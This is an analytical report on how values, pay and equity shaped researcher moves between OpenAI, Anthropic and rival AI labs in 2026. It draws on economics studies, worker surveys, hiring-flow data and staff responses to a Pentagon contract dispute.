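Scott Stern avoided this problem in a 2004 study of postdoctoral biologists, many of whom had received several job offers. He compared offers made to the same person, which holds ability constant. Offers that allowed more scientific work tended to pay less, even when he excluded academic jobs. The result disappeared when he didn't compare offers within each person. Burbano (2016) cites the study in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* as evidence that employers can pay scientists less by catering to their wish to do science.

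Stern's research on this question is the most relevant to frontier labs because it used real job offers to highly trained people whom several employers wanted. But his biologists gave up pay for the chance to do science. That supports the idea that Schwarzer might have given something up to return to research, but it doesn't show that he or anyone else would give up pay over a military contract.

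Burbano tested whether workers would accept less from a company that gives to charity. In her first experiment, she posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do very small jobs, and asked workers for the lowest payment, from nothing to 30 cents, that they would accept for a one-minute task. The company then drew an offer at random, and only workers whose minimum was no higher than the offer could do the task, so workers had no reason to overstate their minimum. Before answering, 342 of the 434 workers in the final sample read about the company's gifts to charity, and the other 92 did not.

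Workers who read about the charity asked for an average of 14.0 cents, compared with 15.8 cents for the others. In her main statistical estimate, the message lowered the pay they asked for by about 12%, a marginally significant difference. The effect was much stronger among workers whose past employers had approved all their work. Without the message, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and the message removed about 6 cents of that gap.

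The second experiment used a real start-up hiring for data entry on Elance, a site for freelancers. Burbano randomly showed some applicants a short statement that the company wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment. Among the 79 people who bid, those who saw it asked for an average of $73, 44% less than the $131 the others asked for. A few very high bids account for part of the difference, which was about $49 after she adjusted for the applicants' characteristics and roughly $30 when she also removed the most extreme bids. The statement also promised excellent service to customers, so she could not be sure which part had lowered the bids.

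Few of these people stood to lose much. A worker who gives up 2 cents for one minute, or a freelancer who bids lower on one job, makes no lasting commitment to the employer. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of what an AI researcher would do with equity worth millions at stake.

Burbano's follow-up questions matter more for frontier labs. Workers who took the charity program as a sign that the employer treated its own people well asked for less money. Feeling good about the program had no clear relationship with pay once she controlled for their other answers. These are only correlations, but they suggest that even a selfish person may accept less from an employer with a good reputation.

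OpenAI's staff had once worried that company policies might cut off access to their equity. A researcher with no opinion about surveillance might still see Anthropic's refusal in February as evidence that it keeps commitments when they become expensive, and so trust its promises about stock more.

### What AI professionals thought of Pentagon work

Surveys can show how common objections to military work are, although the two best-known surveys are old. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. CSET emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at US companies between March and May 2020, and 160 answered.

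Of those who gave an opinion, 38% felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon and nearly 40% were neutral. Less than a quarter felt negative, and 7% extremely so, according to a separate CSET summary. The most common objection was discomfort with how the Pentagon might use the work.

A project's purpose strongly affected whether people were willing to work on it. Aiken and colleagues randomly gave people one of five descriptions of a contract their employer might seek. Of those who read about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86% were willing to work on the project, compared with 42% of those who read about giving American soldiers augmented reality headsets for combat. The groups were tiny, and the 42% was eight people out of 19, but average willingness was significantly higher for humanitarian projects than for battlefield ones.

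RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, surveyed 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021, according to Executive Gov (2022). At least a third of the engineers from three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. Comparing the two surveys, CSET noted that 71% of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, though most accepted a wide range of other military uses. Kalinowski accepted a role for AI in national security but rejected lethal autonomy without human authorization, so her position was fairly ordinary among engineers.

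Her resignation was much less ordinary. When Aiken and colleagues asked what people would do if their employer bid for the contract, the most common answer in the battlefield groups was to avoid working on the project. Resigning or threatening to resign was among the least common answers across the whole survey. An engineer who objects can usually join another team at a large company, and 62% of the respondents worked at companies with more than 10,000 employees. OpenAI had about half that many in early 2026, and the models it supplied to the Pentagon were its main product, so avoiding any connection with the deal would have been harder there.

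Some respondents also said that concerns about the Pentagon had affected their earlier decisions about where to work. This influence is nearly invisible from outside. Counting protest resignations could miss most of the effect of values on hiring, because it leaves out people who never applied.

Both surveys have serious weaknesses as evidence about 2026. About 4% of the people CSET contacted and about 1% of those RAND contacted responded, and people with strong opinions may have been more or less likely to answer. CSET tried removing the references to defense from its invitation and found no clear change in the response rate, which only slightly reduces this concern. Both surveys took place before ChatGPT existed and before the Pentagon punished an AI company for refusing its terms. Neither measured how much pay people would give up to avoid defense work.

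More recent evidence of opinion is harder to interpret. The Next Web reported in 2026 that more than 1,300 employees of AI labs had signed a letter warning that AI development could outpace people's ability to control it. The letter records only people who agreed with it, and signing it is far easier than changing jobs.

The surveys also suggest why OpenAI may not have needed to raise pay across the company after the Pentagon deal. If most of its staff felt neutral or positive about the deal, it could assign the work to them. Staff who objected strongly would raise its costs only if they were hard to replace, which is more likely for a few senior researchers than for engineers in general.

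### Why a job change rarely isolates values

Schwarzer's post mentioned friends, hands-on research, talent, research taste and values, but his move doesn't show how much each one counted, because a researcher who changes labs gets everything about the new lab at once. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, gave other kinds of reasons when she left in the summer of 2026. According to Axios, she said that being a co-founder was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later, she was reported to be returning to OpenAI to study how AI could help improve future AI.

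The desire to work with particular colleagues is especially hard to separate from values. If a few respected researchers join Anthropic because of its approach to safety, others may follow to work with them. Values would then have indirectly caused the later moves, even if those who followed cared little about safety. Computing power and research freedom can also depend on values, because a company that cares about safety research will probably give more of both to the people who do it.

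Belief that a company will succeed creates a different problem, because it raises the expected value of the company's stock. Suppose a researcher with no savings can choose between $100 million in safe Meta shares and Anthropic stock currently valued at $40 million. She thinks the Anthropic stock is equally likely to rise to $200 million or fall to $8 million. That gives it an expected value of $104 million, so someone who shared her estimate and didn't mind risk would choose Anthropic for the money.

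With logarithmic utility, she would value that gamble the same as a guaranteed $40 million, because the average of ln(200) and ln(8) is ln(40). She would need a conviction of 0.92 to accept it. But if she put the chance of the good outcome at 80%, the stock would be worth about $105 million to her and she would need no conviction. Outsiders would see her make the same choice in every case.

Her opinions of the stock and the mission are also probably linked. Someone who admires a company's leaders will tend to trust both their ethics and their business judgment. Taking a principled position may even bring in money. Axios said it was unclear whether refusing the Pentagon's terms had reduced Anthropic's overall revenue, since its app became the most popular in the United States soon afterward.

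Anthropic's interview question about its stock falling to zero, which Axios reported in August, is meant to remove this motive, but candidates give up nothing by answering a hypothetical question. Burbano studied real jobs for this reason, citing research that people's answers to hypothetical questions often differ from what they actually choose, particularly when the question is about helping others.

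The reasons people give after moving are not neutral either. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they rejected why they did so, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026). He explained, "After that's happened five times, the other company gets really sick of it". The employees may be honest, but Anthropic has an interest in which reasons they emphasize, and so do employees who want to please their new employer.

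When every lab can pay millions, outsiders can rarely tell from pay whether someone believes in a company's mission, because they almost never see the competing offers. If they could, and one lab had offered much more than another, the person's choice would help reveal their motives. The Next Web therefore goes a little too far in concluding that money cannot verify anyone's belief in a mission when labs pay this much.

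### What data would separate the motives

The most useful evidence would be a record of competing offers made to the same people, including those they rejected, as in Stern's study. It would need to include salary, equity, vesting terms and each person's existing wealth, as well as the team, computing power and freedom to choose projects that came with each offer. Economists could then estimate how much pay people gave up for each feature of a job. Each lab has its own offer letters but usually sees only part of what its competitors offered. Because there are few top researchers, even a complete record would give only a rough estimate.

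The Pentagon deal could provide a sharper test because it changed the reputations of OpenAI and Anthropic within days but left their researchers, computers and projects much as they were. If Anthropic compared similar offers made in the weeks before and after February 27, a rise in the acceptance rate would suggest that candidates were acting on their values. That evidence would be especially convincing because the government was threatening Anthropic's revenue at the time, which gave candidates a financial reason to stay away. However, Claude's sudden popularity may have made some candidates more optimistic about the stock. Confidentially asking candidates what they expected the stock to be worth before they decided would help separate the two motives.

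A lab could also adapt Burbano's method by randomly sending some candidates a description of its red lines and others a description of its computing resources, then comparing how many accepted. Anthropic doesn't negotiate pay with individuals, so it would have to measure acceptances instead of the salaries people asked for.

Offering new employees a choice between cash and stock would address the equity problem more directly. Someone who joined for the mission but doubted the share price would take the cash. Someone who chose stock would be showing confidence in the company's success, but might also believe in the mission.

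Moves to nonprofits and government institutes may be the easiest evidence to collect, because many are publicly known. People who leave a frontier lab for such a job usually give up further equity and access to the most computing power, so neither can explain the decision. Researchers would still need to know how much money each person had already made. In the logarithmic model, an employee who leaves after selling $50 million of stock gives up much less than one who leaves before any of their stock vests.

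## Who moved between OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals in 2026?

Reporters named at least 17 people who joined OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026 after working for a competitor. Nine went to OpenAI and eight to Anthropic. Four people moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and three moved the other way. Larger data sets show Anthropic well ahead in attracting and keeping staff, but most of their figures cover the years before the Pentagon deal.

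A dash in the last column means that the news reports behind the entry gave no reason from the person who moved.

| Date (2026) | Person | From | To | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Andrea Vallone | OpenAI | Anthropic | – |
| January 14–15 | Barret Zoph, Luke Metz, Sam Schoenholz, Lia Guy | Thinking Machines | OpenAI | – |
| February | Dylan Scandinaro | Anthropic | OpenAI | AI may cause extreme harm and there is little time to prepare |
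| March 3 | Max Schwarzer | OpenAI | Anthropic | Hands-on research, trusted colleagues, Anthropic's talent, taste and values |
| May 19 | Andrej Karpathy | Eureka Labs, his own company | Anthropic | A return to research at a formative time |
| June 6 | Clive Chan | OpenAI | Anthropic | A new challenge, and Anthropic's talent, values and ambition |
| June | Noam Shazeer | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | – |
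| June | John Jumper, Jonas Adler, Alexander Pritzel | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | – |
| July | Lilian Weng | Thinking Machines | OpenAI | Her health, and a more focused job |
| August | Caitlin Kalinowski | OpenAI, until March | Anthropic | – |
| November 4 | Cat Wu | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI's reach, and building agents that people control |
| November 26 | Thariq Shihipar | Anthropic | OpenAI | – |

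### The reasons people gave

In the statements reporters quoted, none of the six people who gave a reason for moving mentioned the Pentagon or pay, though people rarely mention pay in a public announcement.

Scandinaro, who wrote more directly about the dangers of AI than the others who moved, went from AI safety work at Anthropic to OpenAI. He became its head of preparedness, a job that involves planning for severe risks from its models. He warned of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and said there was "not much time" for the work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Someone with these beliefs could reasonably think he would do more good at OpenAI than at a company already known for caution, so concern about safety can lead people away from Anthropic as well as toward it. Scandinaro moved before the Pentagon deal, so he can't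 have been reacting to it.

Vallone had made the opposite move a month earlier. In three years at OpenAI, she founded its model policy research team and led research on how a model should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental health problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reported that she would work under Jan Leike, who had criticized OpenAI's safety record when he left in 2024. Her choice of manager may suggest why she moved, but the article did not quote a reason.

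Chan was the second person OpenAI hired to design its own chips. He was impressed by Anthropic's talent, values and ambition, according to Pulse 2.0's *Clive Chan joins Anthropic after helping build custom AI chip program* (2026). Schwarzer had praised its talent, research taste and values three months earlier. The wording is so similar that "values" may have become a standard compliment for Anthropic, so it is weak evidence of what either man was thinking. Chan also gave a more personal reason, writing that he could not shake the urge to climb a new mountain from the bottom, according to *突发！OpenAI芯片元老加入Anthropic* (2026) from the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (智东西). He also said he doubted that any chip design team was better than the one he was leaving.

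Karpathy joined Anthropic from his own education company, so he was not a 2026 departure from OpenAI, though headlines call him an OpenAI co-founder. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* reported that he would help start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

The most prominent move from Anthropic to OpenAI was that of Cat Wu, who had led product management for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Her last day was October 30. She announced her departure on November 3 and her new job a day later, according to 凤凰网科技's *离职消息公布仅一天，Claude Code前负责人Cat Wu宣布加盟OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider. She wrote that she respected OpenAI, pointed to its more than one billion users, and said she wanted to build AI agents that leave people in control.

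Wu was one of three well-known employees who left Anthropic in under two weeks, shortly before it went public, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞) in *Anthropic Claude Code一姐離職 過檔OpenAI*. Shihipar, an engineer who also worked on Claude Code, had left on October 24. A month later he announced that he had joined OpenAI, as 云头条's *Claude Code 大牛 Thariq 跳槽 OpenAI* (2026) reported. The Journal did not name a new employer for the third, Anthony Morris.

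Wu may have lost less than it seems by leaving Anthropic just before the listing. She joined the company in the summer of 2024, so on an ordinary four-year schedule slightly more than half of her original stock would have vested. OpenAI may have compensated her for the rest, so her move doesn't show that she valued OpenAI's reach more than money.

### Recruits from Thinking Machines and Google

More than half of the 17 recruits came from Thinking Machines or Google DeepMind. Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's startup, supplied five of OpenAI's nine recruits. Most of them had worked at OpenAI before.

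Four of the five moved in January. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, quoted a former OpenAI researcher who said the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise" and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The journalists suggested that staff also left because Thinking Machines probably had less computing power to offer, its stock was riskier, and some had found its product plans unclear.

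Murati and OpenAI gave different accounts of Zoph's exit. Murati reportedly told her staff that she had fired him for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told OpenAI staff that the company did not share Murati's concerns, and that Zoph had told Murati two days earlier that he was thinking of leaving. Simo also said that OpenAI's hiring of Zoph had been "in the works for several weeks". If Anthropic's hiring of Schwarzer took as long, their talks began well before the Pentagon deal.

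Google lost Shazeer and Jumper, two of its most famous researchers, within days of each other in June. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other language models. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, Google had previously paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of the team at his startup, Character.AI. Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Adler and Pritzel, who had worked on AlphaFold with him, soon followed him to Anthropic. Axios noted that one important hire can lead to others, so the moves by Jumper, Adler and Pritzel may reflect little more than one independent decision.

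In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan (2026) about large cash offers from competitors, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of stock in OpenAI and Anthropic before either went public. DeepMind had also made it harder to publish research, with a six-month embargo on some papers. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 had expected a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". This complaint is about values in a broad sense, but not about weapons or surveillance, and it led people to OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

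Well-known researchers are a tiny part of all hiring. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, Axios reported in August. About a quarter of the people OpenAI hired between 2023 and early 2026 came from Google, according to TalentProfile's *OpenAI Talent Pipeline 2026* (2026), which summarizes Business Insider's analysis of data from the workforce research firm Live Data Technologies. Anthropic's main hires of the year included Microsoft's president of AI platform and a co-founder of xAI, according to CRN.

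### SignalFire's eight-to-one flow

The best-known figures on the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic for staff come from SignalFire (2025), which tracks careers through public profiles. It found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost eleven to one in Anthropic's favor.

SignalFire published the ratios without the number of people behind them. Eight to one could mean 80 engineers against 10, or 8 against 1, which would be much less reliable. It is also unclear whether SignalFire adjusted for the size of each company. If it only counted people, and OpenAI had twice as many engineers as Anthropic, an OpenAI engineer would have been only four times as likely to leave for Anthropic as an Anthropic engineer was to leave for OpenAI. SignalFire conceded that some of the movement from DeepMind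 to Anthropic was to be expected, because Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff.

The data come from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and often update late. Someone who leaves a company and doesn't edit their profile appears to have stayed. This would make retention look higher at every company, but it would distort the comparison only if staff at one company were slower to update than staff at the other.

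SignalFire offered several explanations for Anthropic's lead, including autonomy for researchers, flexible work, clear career paths that don't force people into management, and engineers' fondness for Claude, but it tested none of them. Nolan added another explanation, Anthropic's commitment to safety, when she covered the report in June 2025, nine months before the Pentagon deal.

### How growth inflates Zeki's ratios

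Zeki Data, a British research company, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers in 2025 for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta 3. These ratios depend heavily on how fast a company is growing.

Two companies can have very different ratios of hires to departures even if their employees are equally likely to leave. If each begins the year with 1,000 employees and loses 100, a company that hires 200 people has a ratio of 2 to 1, while one that has just raised a lot of money and hires 1,000 has a ratio of 10 to 1.

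The effect of growth can be removed with some algebra. Let *S* be the staff at the start of the year, *D* the number who leave and *R* the ratio, so that the company hires *R* × *D* people. Its growth rate *g* is hires minus departures, divided by the starting staff:

*g* = (*R* × *D* − *D*) / *S* = (*R* − 1) × *D* / *S*

Departures as a share of staff are therefore:

*D* / *S* = *g* / (*R* − 1)

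Zeki found that research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. Dividing these rates by 21 for Anthropic and 4.7 for OpenAI gives about 7% and 21%. The next table compares these results with SignalFire's retention rates, converted to yearly losses by assuming that people were equally likely to leave in their first and second years.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
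|---|---|---|
| People hired for each one who left, 2025 (Zeki) | 22 | 5.7 |
| Average yearly growth since 2022 (Zeki) | 152% | 97% |
| Implied departures, as a share of staff at the start of the year | 7% | 21% |
| Implied departures, as a share of average staff during the year | 4% | 14% |
| Still employed after two years (SignalFire) | 80% | 67% |
| Implied yearly departures | 11% | 18% |

By these estimates, OpenAI lost people at between 1.7 and 3.4 times Anthropic's rate. Two firms with separate data sets both found that OpenAI's rate was higher, but the gap is much smaller than "22 to 1" or "eight times more likely" might suggest.

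The calculation has a serious weakness, because it combines Zeki's ratios for 2025 with its average growth rates since 2022. If OpenAI's research staff grew by only 50% in 2025, the formula gives a departure rate of about 11%, half the first estimate. OpenAI's rate would match Anthropic's 7% only if OpenAI's growth fell to 34%, assuming Anthropic grew at its average rate. That seems unlikely for a company hiring as hard as OpenAI, but no published figure rules it out.

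Such a mismatch can badly distort the estimate for DeepMind. Its ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 to 1 in the spring of 2023 to roughly 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026, while its research staff grew by an average of 27% a year. Putting the latest ratio and the average growth into the formula gives an annual departure rate of 27%, higher than OpenAI's. The true rate is probably lower, because DeepMind now hires so few researchers for each one it loses that its growth has probably slowed.

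Zeki's sample also leaves out managers and executives, including some of the people who matter most here. It covers 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, based on public information. It includes members of technical staff, which is Schwarzer's new title, so he might count as an arrival at Anthropic but not as a departure from OpenAI.

Other estimates of the same ratio vary widely. TalentProfile's summary says OpenAI has gained four engineers for each one lost since 2023, which is close to Zeki's figure. But the earlier ratio attributed to SignalFire was only 2.68 to 1 for Anthropic. If Anthropic was losing 11% of its staff a year, that ratio would mean it grew by just 18%, which can't be right for a company expanding so quickly. The calculation probably covered only some kinds of hires, such as those from other large technology companies.

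Growth distorts average tenure in the other direction, because new employees lower the average. TalentProfile reports that OpenAI's American employees have been there for about 16 months on average, and takes this as a sign of a transient workforce. But a company growing by 97% a year would settle at an average tenure of about 18 months even if nobody ever left. OpenAI as a whole probably grew more slowly than its research staff, so departures may explain part of the short tenure, but growth explains a large part.

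### An automated count of who went where

Keenable, a service that automatically compiles answers from web pages, produced what looks like a complete record of the year's moves. Its *30 researchers changed frontier labs in 2026* (2026) counted 30 direct moves among ten labs by September 9, with nine researchers going to OpenAI and nine to Anthropic, which it called "a dead heat".

This count was higher than one from eight days earlier, when Keenable's *DeepMind bled in June, OpenAI in August* (2026) answered the same question with 20 moves. The later version covered ten labs instead of eight, which may explain some of the increase. However, the number of people leaving Thinking Machines, which both versions covered, also rose from six to ten. Keenable warns that it does not check these results and that they may contain errors.

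The longer version's claim that five co-founders of Thinking Machines returned to OpenAI seems to be wrong. By early August, Axios had counted only four co-founders who had left in the past year, and one of them, Andrew Tulloch, had gone to Meta. The shorter version described the five more cautiously as "founders or senior researchers", which fits Zoph, Metz, Schoenholz, Guy and Weng.

The confirmed moves partly support these totals. Six researchers and engineers are confirmed to have gone straight to Anthropic by September 9: Vallone, Schwarzer, Chan, Jumper, Adler and Pritzel. Seven are confirmed for OpenAI: Scandinaro, Shazeer and the five from Thinking Machines. Kalinowski and the xAI co-founder might account for two of the three people missing from Anthropic's total, though Kalinowski had been away from OpenAI for five months and was not a researcher there.

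So the two companies probably attracted similar numbers of prominent researchers in the first eight months of 2026, but "nine each" is too exact. The totals also don't show where the researchers came from. Only one of the seven who joined OpenAI came from Anthropic, while three of the six who joined Anthropic came from OpenAI.

Keenable also reported that OpenAI lost more staff in August, with Zoph going to Google DeepMind and Metz and Yang Song going to Meta. The August 28 version of Keenable's *frontier lab talent flows* (2026) lists the same moves for Zoph and Metz, but it comes from the same automated service, so it is not independent confirmation. Axios had reported in June that Zoph was leaving OpenAI again. If the rest of Keenable's account is correct, two of the four people OpenAI hired from Thinking Machines in January stayed for less than eight months, though a count of arrivals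 alone would still include them as gains.

### Did the Pentagon deal change the flow?

Anthropic was winning this contest well before February 27, 2026, so the standoff can't have created its advantage. SignalFire's retention analysis covered 2023 and 2024, and Zeki's ratios for the two companies are for 2025. The Live Data Technologies figures appeared in March 2026, too soon to show much of a reaction to the deal.

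The deal could still have made the flow stronger, but no one appears to have published figures that compare it before and after February 27. The new edition of SignalFire's report, released in June, covers staffing at six AI labs but doesn't give retention rates or flows between companies (SignalFire, 2026).

Zeki found that of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. That year includes about six months on either side of the deal, but Zeki did not give separate figures for before and after. It published a ratio over time only for DeepMind.

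The named moves are too few to fill the gap. Before the deal, one person went each way between OpenAI and Anthropic. In the nine months after it, three went to Anthropic, including Kalinowski, and two went to OpenAI. These moves don't suggest a rush to leave OpenAI, though a rush among less famous engineers would not have made the news. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, described a series of departures from OpenAI by July, but people can leave for many reasons and go to many different places.

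These seven moves raise some doubt about whether the old eight-to-one ratio still held. If it did, a random sample of seven would include three or more moves to OpenAI only about 3% of the time. But the sample isn't random, because reporters write about well-known people, and SignalFire counted only engineers. Leaving out Wu, a product manager, raises the probability to about 14%, so the result is no longer very surprising.

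Even Anthropic's own hiring records might not easily settle the question. SignalFire put Anthropic's offer acceptance rate at 95% in an article from January 1, 2026. If that was right, the rate could rise by only five percentage points after the deal, so even a strong reaction among candidates might barely change it. The number of OpenAI employees who applied to Anthropic would be more informative.

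Anthropic's rising valuation could also explain any increase. It more than doubled between February and May and passed OpenAI's, which gave people another reason to move. DeepMind's researchers could serve as a comparison group, because Anthropic's stock would have attracted them as much as OpenAI's researchers, but their employer had not just replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon. If moves to Anthropic rose sharply from OpenAI in the spring of 2026 and much less from DeepMind, OpenAI's Pentagon deal would be a likely cause. Zeki already tracks DeepMind by quarter, so it may well have the data for this comparison.

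## How did other employees at OpenAI and Anthropic respond?

Most people at OpenAI who objected to the Pentagon's demands stayed and protested from inside. Nearly 100 signed an open letter, and some joined colleagues from Google in supporting Anthropic in court. On March 10, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had lost "at least one staffer" over the controversy and named only Kalinowski, while the Journal was counting at least two resignations since the deal. Anthropic had lost a safety researcher in February, and by the fall some of its staff were criticizing it more harshly than Kalinowski had criticized OpenAI.

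### The open letter

The letter, titled "We Will Not Be Divided", came out before OpenAI had a deal with the Pentagon. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signers on February 27, while the Pentagon was still negotiating with both companies. The signers asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for "autonomously killing people without human oversight". The organizers worked for neither company, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

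The signers worried about bargaining as well as ethics. They accused the Pentagon of trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in", in a passage that the blogger Reece (2026) quoted. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote. A company that refuses a contract loses much more if a competitor accepts it, so each has a reason to give in first. The threat would be weaker if both were confident that the other would hold out.

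But employees could reveal only their own opinions; they could not commit their chief executives. A State Department official, Jeremy Lewin, wrote that xAI had already accepted "all lawful uses", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon assault on Anthropic sends shockwaves across Silicon Valley*. The Pentagon would still have had one willing supplier if Google and OpenAI had both refused.

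The number of signers grew quickly. Early on, The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* counted nearly 50 from OpenAI and 175 from Google. The Atlantic later counted nearly 100 from OpenAI, according to Hvylya's *Nearly 100 OpenAI employees back Anthropic's red lines*, which wrongly says the letter appeared after Altman announced his deal. Nolan put the total at nearly 900 by March 10, while TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put it at nearly a thousand.

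About 2% of OpenAI's 4,500 employees signed. Far more probably disliked the two uses, since most of the engineers in RAND's survey had objected to unsupervised lethal AI. Some would have been reluctant to criticize their employer during a negotiation, and others may have trusted Altman to handle it.

More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, asking for the same limits on its Gemini models. The Decoder noted that Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position.

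People disagree about whether OpenAI did what the signers asked. Signers who believed Altman's assurances about the deal could reasonably have felt that the letter had succeeded, but the limits in the contract extract, which they could read the next day, mostly repeated existing law. The signers had not asked OpenAI to refuse military work in general, so they could accept a Pentagon contract and still object to this one.

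### The brief for Anthropic

On March 9, hours after Anthropic sued, 37 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Dean, asked the California court to accept an amicus brief supporting Anthropic. Such briefs come from people who are not parties to a case but have an interest in the result. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists them as "Employees of OpenAI and Google in Their Personal Capacities", so they did not speak for either company.

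They argued mainly that punishing Anthropic would harm the whole industry. *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic* (Zeff, 2026) quotes their claim that it would "undoubtedly have consequences for the United States' industrial and scientific competitiveness". They also warned that it would discourage experts from openly discussing the risks of AI and how to reduce them. An engineer who had no objection to OpenAI's contract could agree with both points. Altman also opposed the designation, so an OpenAI employee who signed was not contradicting the company on the central question.

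The brief is therefore weak evidence of discontent at OpenAI, but it shows that some of its employees would publicly help a competitor whose work their own company was taking over. In June, employees of both companies returned to the court with an argument closer to the original dispute. *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud* (Briseño, 2026) reports that they described the risks of using lethal autonomous weapons without human oversight.

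### What Altman told his staff

Late on Thursday, February 26, Altman told OpenAI's employees in a memo that he was negotiating with the Pentagon, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. He called Anthropic's dispute "an issue for the whole industry" and thought it was really about "control". He wanted an agreement that ruled out anything illegal or "unsuited to cloud deployments" and allowed everything else. His examples of excluded uses were offensive weapons that act autonomously and surveillance inside the United States. He announced the deal late the next day.

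Altman's first chance to take employees' questions about the Pentagon contract came at an all-hands meeting on Tuesday, March 3, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. That was four days after the announcement and a day after he amended the contract. The sequence supports Kalinowski's complaint about haste. Staff could have replied to the memo, but nothing public suggests that OpenAI organized a discussion before committing itself.

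At the meeting, Altman said that the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical advice but did not want its opinion on whether particular military actions were good ideas. "You do not get to make operational decisions," he told staff; those decisions belonged to Hegseth. Employees might approve of the recent American strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, he said, but "you don't get to weigh in on that", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*.

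OpenAI would still have some influence. Newser's *Altman to OpenAI Staff* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted OpenAI's advice on where its models would be useful and would let OpenAI build the safety systems it thought necessary. Altman also predicted that xAI would tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want," implying that the military would get a less careful supplier if OpenAI stayed out.

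Altman's answer about operational decisions did not address what the letter's signers had asked for. Whether to strike Iran is an operational decision, but a supplier can prohibit the use of its model for mass surveillance in advance, without judging any particular mission. Altman suggested that Anthropic's trouble with the Pentagon may have come partly from the company wanting to make operational decisions, but Judge Lin later found no evidence for this.

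Some staff defended the deal. Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security partnerships, argued on LinkedIn that critics were attaching too much importance to one provision in one contract. She thought the way OpenAI supplied its models mattered more, because keeping them in the cloud would prevent the military from building them into weapons or sensors. Her job gave her an interest in the deal, but her argument is a serious one about weapons. It is less convincing about surveillance, since a model in the cloud can still analyze huge amounts of data on Americans.

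Supporters of a company's decision have little reason to write open letters, so the deal may have been more popular inside OpenAI than the public record suggests. No one has published a poll of its staff.

### Mrinank Sharma and Anthropic's safety pledge

Sharma, who joined Anthropic in August 2023, led its safeguards research team. He left on February 9, 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*, and posted his farewell letter to colleagues on X the same day. His departure came over two weeks before Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms.

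Most of Sharma's letter was about the state of the world. He wrote that the "world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises". Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reported that he had achieved what he hoped to at Anthropic and was proud of his work. He criticized the company only briefly and in general terms, writing that during his time there he had often seen how hard it is to let "our values govern our actions". The American Bazaar took this to mean that Anthropic's conduct fell short of its public statements. But "our" could also include Sharma himself, and he gave no example in the passages reporters quoted.

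Bobrowsky, in the Journal, linked Sharma's departure to a change in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing powerful models, to halt development if it could not control the risks. It has since removed that pledge, as The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) noted. Anthropic published the new version of the policy on February 24, two weeks after Sharma left. He may well have known about the change beforehand, but the quoted parts of his letter don't mention it.

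Anthropic said that stopping alone could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would continue and set the pace. It had hoped governments would eventually impose similar requirements on all developers, but they had not. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing regular risk reports.

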